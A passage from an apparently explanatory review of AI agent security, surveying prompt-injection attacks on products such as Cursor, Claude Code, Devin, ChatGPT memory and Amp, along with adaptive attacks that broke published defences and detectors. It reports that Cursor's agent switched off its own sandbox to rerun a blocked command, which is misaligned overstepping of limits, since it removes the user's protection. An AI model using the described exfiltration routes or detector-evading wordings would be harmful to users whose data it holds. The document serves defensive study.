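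This is weak evidence in the tools' favour, because a developer who misuses a library may never find out. The program runs and users can log in, but nothing shows that an attacker could log in too. Hermann and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which developers relied on security libraries and still wrote insecure code. One architect complained that documentation rarely shows common mistakes. If an interface makes the insecure choice look the same as the secure one, the developer's ignorance is only part of the cause, and a safer interface might prevent more errors than a training course. The shop's email tool, which accepts any recipient, has this defect.

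Companies that build machine-learning systems showed a similar mix of causes before agents were common. A 2023 study by Mink and others, as summarised by Zhang and colleagues, found that teams did not defend against adversarial inputs, which are crafted to make a model fail, because they lacked educational resources and motivation from their organisations. They also tended to leave the matter to "security guys" or "IT guys". Each group can leave prompt injection to the other in the same way, since a security team may regard it as the model's problem and a machine-learning team may regard it as a matter of permissions.

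In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents, mostly at large technology companies, and surveyed another 80 practitioners. In the interviews, held between February and May 2026, the builders said that teams were sometimes reluctant to add safeguards that might reduce an agent's performance, even when they recognised the danger. One said, "Everyone knows it is dangerous, but for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed".

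These builders had the knowledge. In the survey, about 81 per cent rated it effective to enforce high-risk restrictions outside the prompt, with measures such as least privilege, sandboxing and human approval. The study doesn't report how many teams did so. The remark describes a builder whom a security course would not change, but a single remark can't show how common that attitude is.

### The coding model as builder

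People who build agents increasingly leave the programming to other agents. Eighteen of the 20 people Lyu and colleagues interviewed used coding agents in their daily work, and one said that he had not written a line of code in six months. Lyu and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude Code wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. When a model writes a harness or a tool, it makes many of the decisions attributed to the builder in a threat model.

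People may not check those decisions. One interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, so colleagues had started to give up reading them. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 58.2 per cent of the changes agents proposed to popular GitHub projects received no explicit review.

Early chat models were poor at noticing security problems that nobody mentioned. In *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) put 300 programming questions containing vulnerable code from the website Stack Overflow to Claude 3, GPT-4 and Llama 3. The models warned about the vulnerability in 12.6 to 40 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. In one example, a developer wanted to remove stray characters from a file of web addresses. All three models solved that problem, but none mentioned that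 the developer's program had switched off the check that a website is genuine. These models are now several generations old, so the rates are only of historical interest.

Newer tests run the code a model writes and score it twice. Functional tests check whether it does its job, and security tests check whether it withstands particular attacks. The table gives results that Guo and colleagues report or cite. In SeCodePLT, models write short pieces of Python code. In SusVibes, they add new features to real software projects, and the code is checked with each project's own tests and with tests for a vulnerability that the project once had to fix. SWE-agent and Codex are harnesses. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

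| Test | Harness and model | Code works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% | 21% |
| SusVibes, 48 tasks | Codex, Qwen3.6 | 51.4% | 6.9% | 13.5% |
| SeCodePLT, 129 tasks | Codex, Qwen3.6 | 51.3% | 41.7% | 81.3% |

The same harness and model produced mostly secure code on short tasks but mostly insecure code in real projects. Guo and colleagues examined 30 of the project tasks that Codex had completed insecurely. About half required knowledge of how the particular project handles security, such as the permission rules of a content management system. In another task, in Jinja, a program that fills in web page templates, Codex applied a general rule too narrowly. It made the values of a page element's attributes safe, as the usual guidance requires, but did not check the attributes' names, where an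 attacker could insert code.

These results don't establish how the best current models perform. Claude 4 Sonnet dates from 2025, and the version of Qwen3.6 that Guo and colleagues used is a fairly small open model. Stronger models may do much better. The tests also measure flaws in ordinary code, not whether a model would give a support agent an administrator's credential. Still, they show that a high score for working code is little evidence of security, since code that passed the functional tests failed the security tests between a fifth and almost nine-tenths of the time.

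### A flaw that returns after the fix

*PRECEPT* assumes something close to the pairing of a naive builder and an attacker who looks for mistakes, with a coding agent as the builder. The agent tries to meet the requirements of ordinary tasks that no attacker controls, but it introduces a vulnerability because it lacks the necessary knowledge, overlooks it or misapplies it. An attacker then exploits the finished software through its inputs. Guo and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the tasks or the tests. They call code secure if it passes the security tests, so their results cover only the attacks in those tests.

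Before proposing a remedy, the researchers checked whether agents learn from such errors. They ran the harnesses Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all with Qwen3.6 as the model, so the results do not describe the products that OpenAI and Anthropic sell with their own models. Each of 14 sequences began with a task for which all three agents had written working but insecure code. The researchers showed each agent the failed security tests, without naming the vulnerability, and asked it to fix the code. The agents succeeded in 85.7 per cent of cases. The researchers later gave them other tasks prone to the same type of vulnerability.

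In a new session, agents that had been corrected made the same type of error in 26.7 per cent of runs, compared with 27.5 per cent for agents that had never seen the earlier failure, so the correction had no measurable effect. When the correction was still in the conversation, the error rate on an immediately following variant of the same problem fell from 36.7 to 13.9 per cent, but the rate on a different problem with the same type of vulnerability did not fall. The agents could write secure code for the problem they had been corrected on, but did not recognise the same type of vulnerability in a different problem.

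Guo and colleagues also tested whether advice would help agents that had not seen the earlier failure. Some of the advice came from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on secure programming.

| Advice in the prompt | Runs with the vulnerability |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| A one-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 OWASP principles | 24.2% |
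| Only the relevant OWASP principles | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, restated for that class of code | 16.7% |
| Instructions written for the task | 6.9% |

The first three kinds of advice made no measurable difference, although an OWASP principle directly addressed the vulnerability in 19 of the 27 later tasks. A single instruction had a much larger effect on the students in the password experiments. One likely reason is that the students were told what to protect, while an agent given a general reminder has to identify the risks itself. If so, builders who add "write secure code" to a prompt can expect little improvement.

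Guo and colleagues' remedy, also called PRECEPT, is a library of principles that the agent reads before each task. The system starts with published guidance and revises it in a loop. The agent attempts a set of training tasks, and a second set of agents, running on the same model, works out why each attempt failed. The relevant principle may be missing from the library, the agent may not have opened it or may have misapplied it, or it may be so strict that the code rejects legitimate input. The second set of agents then drafts a revision that specifies when the principle applies, what the code must check, and what it must still allow. In one example, the original principle was to validate the address to which a website redirects its visitors. The agent's check still let through unusually formatted addresses that lead to another site, so the system made the principle more precise.

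The system keeps a revision only if new runs suggest that it improves security and does not reduce the share of code that works by clearly more than three percentage points. On 129 tasks unlike those in training, the share of working code that was secure rose from 80–82 per cent to 97–98.5 per cent, depending on the harness. Only about half of the attempts produced working code, so the share of all attempts that both worked and passed the security tests was lower, rising from 37–42 per cent to 48–51 per cent. In the 14 sequences, the rate at which agents repeated an earlier type of error fell to 11.5 per cent.

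Codex could use the published principle on limiting resources such as memory only when told where it applied. It never wrote secure code for tasks that required such a limit, either without advice or with the published principles. Once the library stated where the limit applies and what to check, Codex succeeded in 68 per cent of runs.

A principle can also be applied too widely. One learned from tasks about exposing private data recommended a way of filling in templates that broke a different kind of template, so a greeting to Alice came out with her name in stray brackets. The method also brought no gain in real software projects. With a library learned from SusVibes, 13.0 per cent of Codex's working code was secure, compared with 13.5 per cent without one. Lessons about one project did not carry over to others, and the agent never opened any of the principles on 10 of the 30 project tasks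 that the researchers examined.

### When the model remembers a bad habit

People and coding models can also reinforce each other's mistakes. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat model with a "security-unaware developer" and no outside attacker. The developer tells an assistant to remember a preference that makes debugging easier, such as skipping the check that a website is genuine. The assistant stores the preference and applies it months later to software that customers use.

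The researchers tested four assistants, ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok, on tasks in five programming languages. For each task they stored a preference for the insecure method, always explaining that it made debugging easier. This raised the share of vulnerable code by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points, depending on the assistant and the language. In one case ChatGPT switched from a sound encryption method to a weak one that reveals repeated patterns in the original text. The assistants also issued more warnings, but warnings increased less than vulnerabilities did. ChatGPT mentioned the stored preference in only 2.3 per cent of cases and Gemini in 10.3 per cent, so a developer who had forgotten it would rarely have learned why the code was insecure.

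The experiment shows what happens when a stored preference matches the task exactly, but not how often that occurs. The researchers found about 24,300 results on GitHub for a search combining words such as "remember", "ignore ssl" and "debug", but acknowledge that many may be duplicates or irrelevant. They tested ChatGPT and Gemini in the summer of 2025, using models that are no longer current.

Explicitly requiring secure code reduced the share of vulnerable code by roughly 20 to 34 percentage points, but also reduced the share of working code by up to 16 points. The security improvement is much larger than Guo and colleagues observed from a security instruction. The two results are compatible because here the developer's preference had led the assistant to avoid a method it would otherwise have used, and the instruction only had to reverse that.

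### Ignorance, incentives and unapplied knowledge

The clearest evidence is of security knowledge that builders have but don't apply. Students were far more likely to attempt a secure solution when told to, and coding agents corrected most of their vulnerabilities after seeing a failed security test. But a failed test gives the agent an example of the problem as well as a reminder to be secure. A successful fix therefore shows that the agent can repair a known flaw, which is easier than noticing an unknown one.

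Missing knowledge is harder to measure, because people don't report their own misconceptions. Such gaps probably matter more in agent security than in password storage. Only 1 of Zhang and colleagues' 28 developers raised prompt injection without being asked about it, and builders have no remedy for it as simple and well established as hashing. The insecure code in real projects points to another gap, because general security training would not have taught the coding agent a particular program's permission rules.

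Evidence about incentives comes mostly from interviews, where blaming customers or deadlines is more comfortable than admitting ignorance. The incentive explanation is still credible because regulated and unregulated fields differ, and because one interviewee said that everyone on the team knew the danger, an admission that reflects badly on the whole team.

A threat model with a naive builder should therefore treat naivety as taking a precaution only when something in the work calls for it, such as a customer's request, a legal requirement or a failing test, rather than as ignorance. A skilled engineer or a capable coding model could then make the same mistake as the shop's developer, because nothing in the shop's request for an agent that answers email calls for a narrower credential.

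## Which mistakes recur in agents that people use?

Agents in everyday use, including some from companies with large security teams, have had the same weaknesses as the shop's invented support agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks that researchers published in 2024 and 2025 and identifies which of five security principles each one violated.

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that violated it |
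|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data never reaches untrusted places, even indirectly | All eleven |
| Least privilege | Each component has only the permissions its task needs | Microsoft 365 Copilot, Devin (two attacks), Cursor, Claude Code, AI ClickFix |
| Complete mediation | The reference monitor checks every request | Microsoft 365 Copilot, DeepSeek, Terminal DiLLMa |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers cannot alter the trusted computing base | ChatGPT's memory, Amp |
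| Human weak link | The design allows for people's errors | ChatGPT Operator, AI ClickFix |

The table follows the paper's summary, which differs from the paper's detailed accounts in three cases. The detailed accounts add least privilege for ChatGPT's memory and complete mediation and tamper resistance for Cursor, but mention only information flow for Operator.

The counts don't measure how common each mistake is, because ten of the eleven attacks come from one blog, Embrace the Red, which the paper also lists as an affiliation. Many of the attacks by its author, the security researcher J. Rehberger, aim to get data out of a system, which may be why all eleven violate secure information flow. Knowing that every attack violates this principle gives a builder little idea of what to fix, so grouping the attacks by the mistake that allowed them is more useful.

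### Excess permission

Devin, a coding agent, came with a testing tool that made programs on its machine reachable from the internet. The tool's builder let it work on any port (a numbered channel through which a program accepts connections), although a developer needs only one to preview a website. An instruction on a web page led Devin to put its entire file system online.

AI ClickFix is an attack adapted from a trick that criminals use on people. An agent followed a series of harmless-looking steps on a web page and ended up pasting a command into a terminal. Nothing stopped the agent from copying text from its browser into its terminal. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests requiring the user's consent before text passes between the two, but concedes that this would burden users with decisions they may not be equipped to make.

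Both the builders' and the user's choices mattered in the attack on Cursor, an AI-powered code editor. A malicious ticket in Jira, a program for tracking tasks, made Cursor leak secrets from the project and cloud credentials stored elsewhere on the computer. Cursor's builders had let the agent read files outside the project. But the attack worked only if the user had turned off approval prompts, either for the Jira tool or altogether.

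Many users do grant such freedom. UpGuard (2026), which sells tools for finding risky configurations, analysed more than 18,000 agent configuration files from public GitHub repositories. About one in five let a coding agent delete any file without asking, almost 20 per cent let it save changes to the project's main repository without review, and 14.5 per cent let it run any Python program.

UpGuard's press release presents these figures as shares of developers, but one developer may have several files and a team may share one. The release doesn't explain how UpGuard chose the files, and people who publish their settings may differ from people who don't. The files also don't show where the agent ran, and unrestricted deletion does little harm on a disposable machine with nothing valuable on it. The scan shows that thousands of public files grant these permissions, but not what share of developers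 take a serious risk.

### Missing authentication

OpenClaw is a personal agent that people install themselves, and it can send email, schedule meetings and manage tasks. In early 2026 the security company SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet, according to TechRadar's *'The math is simple'*. It also counted 28,663 separate internet addresses hosting a control panel, probably fewer because several installations can share an address. Another organisation's scan could produce different figures because people start and shut down installations all the time, and because the software was formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, so a search for only one name might miss some installations.

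A control panel that anyone can reach may still require a password. According to SecurityScorecard, about 63 per cent of the deployments, or about 25,000 installations, appeared vulnerable to a takeover of the host machine. If the same share applies to addresses, the figure is about 18,000. TechRadar's headline therefore overstates the finding when it describes hackers gaining full control of more than 28,000 systems.

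The installations were concentrated at large hosting companies, which suggests that many people had copied the same insecure setup. Jeremy Turner of SecurityScorecard offered another explanation, that security had not been a priority in OpenClaw's development because AI had written it. An external scan cannot test either explanation.

Requiring a login is not enough if the checks behind it are incomplete. Paperclip is an open-source program for running groups of agents as "zero-human companies". Layani's *Breaking the Paperclip* describes three flaws that the security firm Oasis found in it and disclosed publicly in August 2026. In the mode meant for networks, users had to sign in, but anyone could register without confirming an email address and then approve their own request for a lasting credential. Only administrators could create a new company directly, but other users could import one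 from a file, and that file could define an agent that runs commands on the server. Paperclip's developers had treated an import as a transfer of data, although it in effect installed a program.

Paperclip also relied on each part of its interface to check who was making a request. Layani found several parts where the developers had forgotten the check, including one that would reveal a company's task data to anyone who knew the right identifier. If an interface refuses every request by default, except for a short list of public ones, forgetting to list one causes a fault that users notice and report.

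### Trust in anything local

Paperclip's third flaw was in its default mode for running on a developer's own computer. The program treated any request to the computer's local address as if it came from the administrator. A computer uses this address to communicate with itself, and other machines cannot reach it directly. Paperclip's developers assumed that only the computer's owner could send such a request.

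But a browser runs on the same computer and executes code from every website the user visits. Browsers normally prevent a page from one site from reading another's data, but they identify sites by name, and a name's owner chooses the address it points to. In a long-known attack called DNS rebinding, the attacker points a malicious site's name to the visitor's own computer. The malicious page could then give Paperclip orders as its administrator, including orders to run commands. Paperclip now checks the site name in each request and rejects unfamiliar ones.

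Local files can be just as misleading. Several coding tools include a browser so that the agent can preview the software it is building. On 29 October 2026, the firm Forever Security published flaws in five of them (Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop). Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) explains that an ordinary browser treats every page as hostile, so a page cannot run commands on the computer, a local file cannot read other files, and only the browser can write in the address bar. The tools' developers relaxed these rules to make previews work, and the researchers could break one of the rules in each tool.

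Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop all treated a file on the developer's disk as the developer's own, even if a stranger had written it. In all three, a page stored in a downloaded project could read files from anywhere on the disk once the developer clicked a link to it. Codex did not confine such pages to the project's folder. VS Code and Claude Desktop did, but their check did not cover background scripts that a page can start. In Copilot, a page could display a false web address above a fake login form. In Cursor, a page could hide a command for the agent behind a harmless-looking button, although this depended on the model and did not always work.

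Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, regards Forever Security's report as partly advertising because the company sells monitoring for agents, but finds the technical details well documented. Cursor and GitHub fixed their flaws in October, which also supports the findings. Codex and VS Code had no fix when the report appeared.

An agent can also mistake a forged click for the user's. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, an agent that works inside the browser, has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm Manifold Security found the agent never checked whether a person had made the click. Any other extension in the browser could imitate one and have Claude read the user's email and calendar. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks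 on several browsers with built-in agents. These attacks work much like cross-site request forgery, which web developers have dealt with for decades and in which one website makes a visitor's browser act on another.

### Unrestricted outgoing traffic

ChatGPT's Mac app had a feature called Memories, which kept information about the user for later conversations. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how the app could store an instruction hidden in a document or website as a memory. From then on, the app would send all the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image from that server and including the user's words in the image's address.

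Two assumptions failed. The first was that Memories held only what the user wanted it to hold. ChatGPT treated the stored text as a trusted record of the user's preferences, but strangers could write to it. Blocking those writes would have prevented a hostile page from affecting later conversations. The second assumption was that loading an image only brings data in. The app could contact any server, even when the user's request didn't call for it, so a stored instruction could make it send conversations out through image requests. Limiting the app to approved servers would have prevented this. Without either protection, a single hostile page could expose a user's data for weeks.

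The other attacks used different ways out:

- Microsoft 365 Copilot followed instructions in a malicious message, searched the user's private data and hid what it found in a link. The data left when the user clicked.
- OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, copied personal details from a website where the user had logged in and pasted them into a text box on the attacker's page.
- Devin could send secrets out through shell commands, through its browser or in the address of an image.

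A builder who blocks these routes one at a time has to think of them all. Refusing outgoing traffic by default avoids this and suits agents with fixed jobs. It is harder to do for a browsing agent, because nobody can list every site it may need. Permitted services can also pass requests on, as OpenAI found when its agents used a package service to get around network restrictions in the Hugging Face incident.

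### Settings that the agent can rewrite

Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, kept a list of commands it could run without asking the user in a settings file that it could edit. An injected instruction could therefore make Amp add a command to the list and then run it. Amp's builders evidently expected the agent to edit the project and the user to edit the settings, but nothing enforced that division. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends preventing the agent from changing such files and requiring a person to approve any change.

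Approval helps only if the person sees what they are approving. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found a flaw they called GhostApproval in six coding assistants. It relies on symbolic links, which are file names that lead to a file elsewhere on the disk. A malicious project could contain a link that looked like an ordinary project file but led to a sensitive file outside the project. According to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*, the reasoning from Claude Code's model correctly described one such link as leading to Claude's own settings, but the harness then asked the user only whether to edit a project settings file.

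In Windsurf, another of the assistants, the agent changed the file before showing users the dialogue to accept or reject the change. Wiz described the dialogue as an "undo mechanism", which could come too late. By the time users saw it, the attacker's login key was already in the file that controls remote access to the computer.

In Forever Security's test, the sandbox blocked the attacker's command, but Cursor's agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the malicious page instructed it to do so. Cursor's developers had provided the right protection but gave control of it to the agent it was supposed to contain.

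### Incomplete command allowlists

Coding agents run so many commands that approving each one would be tiresome. Builders therefore write an allowlist of commands that need no approval. Claude Code's allowlist wrongly included "ping", which checks whether another machine responds. In one attack, text hidden in a code file told Claude Code to read a file of secret keys and then run "ping", which sent the keys off the developer's computer without anyone's consent.

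The "ping" command can leak data, though it looks harmless because its purpose is to test a connection. Before a computer can contact a machine by name, it has to look up the machine's address, and the lookup sends the name, which can include stolen data, to a server that the name's owner can control. Anthropic's developers had guarded against such leaks through other commands, but they seem to have judged "ping" by its usual purpose and missed this side effect.

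*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies two violations. The secrets reached an unknown domain, and the agent had more freedom than it needed, because it could run permitted commands with any arguments at any time. Requiring approval for "ping" would close one route for leaking secrets. A builder who also restricts which names the computer can look up no longer has to know every side effect of every command.

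An allowlist offers little protection if it includes a programming language. A Python program can read files, delete them and contact other machines, so the 14.5 per cent of files in UpGuard's scan that let agents run any Python code in effect allowed most other commands too.

In two of the eleven attacks, builders treated the model's output as text to display, although the program that received it could also execute it. In an attack on DeepSeek's chat service, an uploaded file contained an encoded script, which got past input filtering. The model decoded the script, and the victim's browser ran it, which stole the token that kept the victim logged in. Terminal DiLLMa affected command-line tools that print a model's output directly to the terminal. Terminals interpret certain character sequences as commands, so an injected instruction could make the model output sequences that, for example,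 altered the user's clipboard.

### Demonstrations and confirmed attacks

Most of this evidence comes from researchers attacking their own accounts and machines. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls its eleven cases real-world attacks. They involved real products, but the paper relies on researchers' write-ups and identifies no victims. ITPro reports no evidence that anyone has exploited GhostApproval outside research.

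SC Media quotes several experts on how much damage the Paperclip flaws could do, but names no victims. CraftedSignal's *Remote Code Execution in Paperclip via DNS Rebinding* (2026) notes that the local-mode flaw is not in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. This is weak reassurance, since a developer might never notice such an attack. Field Effect reports that Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing attacks, has a ready-made module for the network-mode flaw, so exploiting it on unpatched servers takes little skill.

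Some attackers have moved quickly when a flaw became known. Infosecurity Magazine's *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* mentions a bug in Langflow, a tool for building agents, that someone exploited within 20 hours. The evidence about OpenClaw is less clear. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the exposed installations to earlier breach activity, but this correlation doesn't show that the attackers got in through OpenClaw. TechRadar reports that people have used OpenClaw to spread malware through GitHub, which is different from taking over an exposed agent.

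Figures for hijacked add-ons are harder to interpret. The security firm AIR reported that 925 "skills", packages of instructions that extend an agent, had been taken from their original maintainers and had reached 134,000 agents. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) leaves unclear whether criminals or researchers took them and describes no resulting theft.

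### Amateurs and well-staffed companies

At least nine of the eleven attacks were on named commercial products, including some from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The exposed OpenClaw installations and the permissive configuration files, by contrast, mostly reflect choices by people who install or use an agent. Some of these people are professionals too, and neither scan could distinguish them from hobbyists.

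The large companies had often built a protection that missed one case. Claude Code asked for approval before running commands but exempted "ping", and VS Code confined a page but not its background scripts. Exposing a control panel to the internet is a cruder error, but large companies made crude errors too. Codex had no folder check at all, and Claude for Chrome accepted any click as the user's.

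Separate companies can also overlook the same check, even when they can afford security experts. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all let users pin a plugin, meaning to keep it at one reviewed version. AIR found that all four requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it, so an attacker could substitute malicious code. In Claude Code and Codex, automatic updates could deliver this code to people who had chosen a reviewed plugin and done nothing since.

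This evidence can't show whether amateurs or companies make such mistakes more often. Researchers have good reason to test famous products, where a flaw affects many people and attracts attention, and scans find only what is visible from outside. Researchers and scans would probably both miss the shop's support agent, because it has no public configuration file or exposed control panel and a researcher looking for an important flaw would be unlikely to choose it.

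## How strong an attacker should be assumed?

The shop's support agent could face a bored customer trying a trick from a forum, a criminal sending the same email to thousands of shops, or a specialist willing to work on an attack for weeks. A defence that stops the customer may do nothing against the specialist, so a builder has to decide which attacker a defence must stop before judging whether it is good enough. Researchers disagree about how strong that attacker should be.

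### Placing the shop's attacker

Chu ranks attackers from weakest to strongest on three separate scales, position, knowledge and persistence, but does not rank their goals. An attacker can be high on one scale and low on another. One of Chu's examples is GCG, a method that uses a model's internal weights to calculate text that makes the model misbehave. An attacker using it is an outsider and needs only one interaction, but has full knowledge of the model. Another example is a "sleeper agent", a model that someone upstream has trained to behave normally until a trigger appears.

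The stranger who emails the shop is an outsider who wants to extract private data. In practice the stranger sees only the agent's replies, although a threat model that follows Kerckhoffs's principle would assume the stranger also knows the agent's design. One email may be enough, but the stranger can write every day. Because the agent has the administrator's credential, an instruction injected by a single email could also make it write text into an order record, which it would read weeks later while answering somebody else.

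In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead use a single scale of strength to rank attackers who target agents that search the web and write reports.

| Level | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing, as there is no attacker | The agent invents a reference |
| C1 | Publish web pages | A page written to rank well in searches |
| C2 | Edit popular pages that others run | A forum comment or wiki edit |
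| C3 | Insert entries into search results | An advertisement or malicious search tool |
| C4 | Send the agent requests | A malicious user |
| C5 | Watch the agent's searches or traffic | A search company |
| C6 | Control a supplier | A tool server or a crawling service |

Luo and colleagues list the levels from weakest to strongest, but the order is not strict. A C5 attacker only watches, so it cannot plant an instruction as a C1 attacker can. Low-level attackers can also do damage. In one C2 study that Luo and colleagues cite, changing about 13 words on a single popular page got that page into 38 to 51 per cent of an agent's reports.

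The stranger who emails the shop's support agent does not fit any level exactly. C1 is the closest, because the stranger controls only the text they write. But an attack placed on a web page works only if the agent finds the page, while the support agent reads every email. The stranger also gets a reply, as a C4 user would, and can learn from it. Email is therefore a better starting point for an attacker than a web page.

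Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies and found that none examined a C6 attacker, which they call a gap in the research. But Chu lists a real incident with such an attacker, in which a tool that let agents send email through a service called Postmark leaked messages by blind copy. If the shop's developer had installed that tool, the attacker would not have needed prompt injection.

### The case for a worst-case attacker

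An experiment on a defence called MELON supports Kerckhoffs's principle by showing that keeping a design secret may provide little protection. MELON runs the model twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the instruction probably came from the tools' output, not the user. An attacker who doesn't know about the second run should find this defence hard to get past.

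In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked the MELON defence with an automated search that had no information about its design, and succeeded 76 per cent of the time. When they gave the search full details of the design, it soon produced attacks that included a note telling any system that was only summarising the text to ignore the attacker's instruction. Success rose to 95 per cent, so keeping the design secret had lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points.

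MELON was one of 12 published defences in the study, and most of their inventors had reported attack success rates close to zero. Those reports came from fixed lists of known attacks, or from attack programs that nobody had adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers instead. The attacker proposes some texts, scores them by how the model responds, keeps the most promising and uses them to write the next batch. They did this in four ways:

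- Gradient methods use the model's internals to calculate which changes of wording would help. Nasr and colleagues found these still unreliable on language models.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model, rewarding it for texts that work.
- Search has a language model rewrite the best texts so far, round after round.
- Human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 entrants.

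The researchers chose whichever method they expected to work best on each defence. Four of the defences were detectors, separate models that screen text for attacks. Two others, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and tries to make the model break its own rules.

| Defence | Approach | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks text, or repeats the user's request | Search | Above 95% |
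| RPO | Adds an optimised warning | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detector | Search | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Reinforcement learning | Above 80% |
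| MELON | Runs the model twice | Search | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |

The rates are not comparable, because each defence faced the test its inventors had used. For Data Sentinel, for example, the figure is how accurately the model performed the attacker's task. But the table does show how much a defence's result against a fixed list of attacks can differ from its result against an attacker who adapts. MetaSecAlign had let through 2 per cent of the attacks on such a list.

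Many of the successful texts would not look like attacks to a detector or a person. One told the agent that company policy required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a temporary file, and gave the file's number. Another presented the attacker's task as a security check required before the agent could do the user's task. A detector strict enough to catch such sentences would also block much ordinary business mail.

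On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human entrants collectively succeeded every time. Hundreds of people competed and one success counted for all of them, so a single criminal would not do as well.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately put no tight limit on the attacker's computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. They accept that much real security, including encryption, depends on how difficult an attack is, but point out that no existing computer can break good encryption. A defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day offers no comparable protection. Such a break is a sound reason to reject a claim that a defence is secure, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to use a day's computing to get the shop's customer list.

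### Which defences have held since

Later tests assumed a weaker attacker. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes someone who can post text that an agent will read, can rent a good language model and can see only whether an attack worked. The attacker doesn't know which defence is running or what the user has asked for. This closely matches the stranger in the shop example, who would know the attack had worked because the customer list would arrive in the mailbox.

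The attacking model reads a ranking of its earlier attempts, guesses what kind of defence is active and writes a new text. It gets six rounds. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model, this raised the success rate against PIGuard from zero to 28 per cent. The rate was 71 per cent in the earlier study, in which the attacker could also see the detector's confidence score. The set-ups differed in other ways too, so access to that score may explain only part of the difference. On an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate against PIGuard reached only 4.6 per cent.

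The user's request also affected how often this modest attacker succeeded. Ma and colleagues separated tasks that state exactly what to do from tasks where the agent learns what to do from something it reads, such as "do everything on my to-do list". Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded in 17.3 per cent of the first kind and 54.2 per cent of the second. Answering a customer's email is close to the second kind, because the email determines what the agent should do.

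Defences that restrict what the agent can do resisted attacks much better than defences that try to recognise hostile text. Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions, kept the attacker's success rate at or below 11 per cent on every kind of task. So did ROPE, which tracks where the values in a tool call came from. CaMeL, which also tracks information flow, was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced the agent's ability to do ordinary work more than any other defence did. Ma and colleagues invented ROPE, so somebody else needs to check its result.

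Narisetty, Kore and colleagues ran a small independent test of Progent in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). In their tests, Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack they designed to get around it did no better, at 2.6 per cent. They used one weak model and one handwritten attack template, and they warn that a stronger, optimised attack might still work.

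Ordinary code also withstood attacks in a test of secret-keeping. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking agent that refined its methods over hundreds of rounds against nine set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked, but a program that checked replies before sending them let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The shop could not copy this directly, because its replies routinely contain names and addresses. A program can look for a few known secrets, but the shop's program would have to know whose names and addresses they were.

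An attack may also fail because the attacker is weak rather than because the defence is strong. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way to train models against injection, reports trying a published attack program on several defended models. In most cases the program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The researchers did not count this as evidence that the defences were robust.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, shows why that caution is justified. It used 16 attacking agents in eight pairs, which could read a shared ranking of the best attack texts and leave notes for one another. Together they had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 tasks. When the attackers ran on any of three smaller Gemini models, the strongest defender, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted them on every task for the first 150 attempts,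 so an evaluator who stopped there would have reported a perfect score. When the attackers ran on Argon itself, they succeeded on 13 per cent of the tasks within 150 attempts and on 34 per cent within 320.

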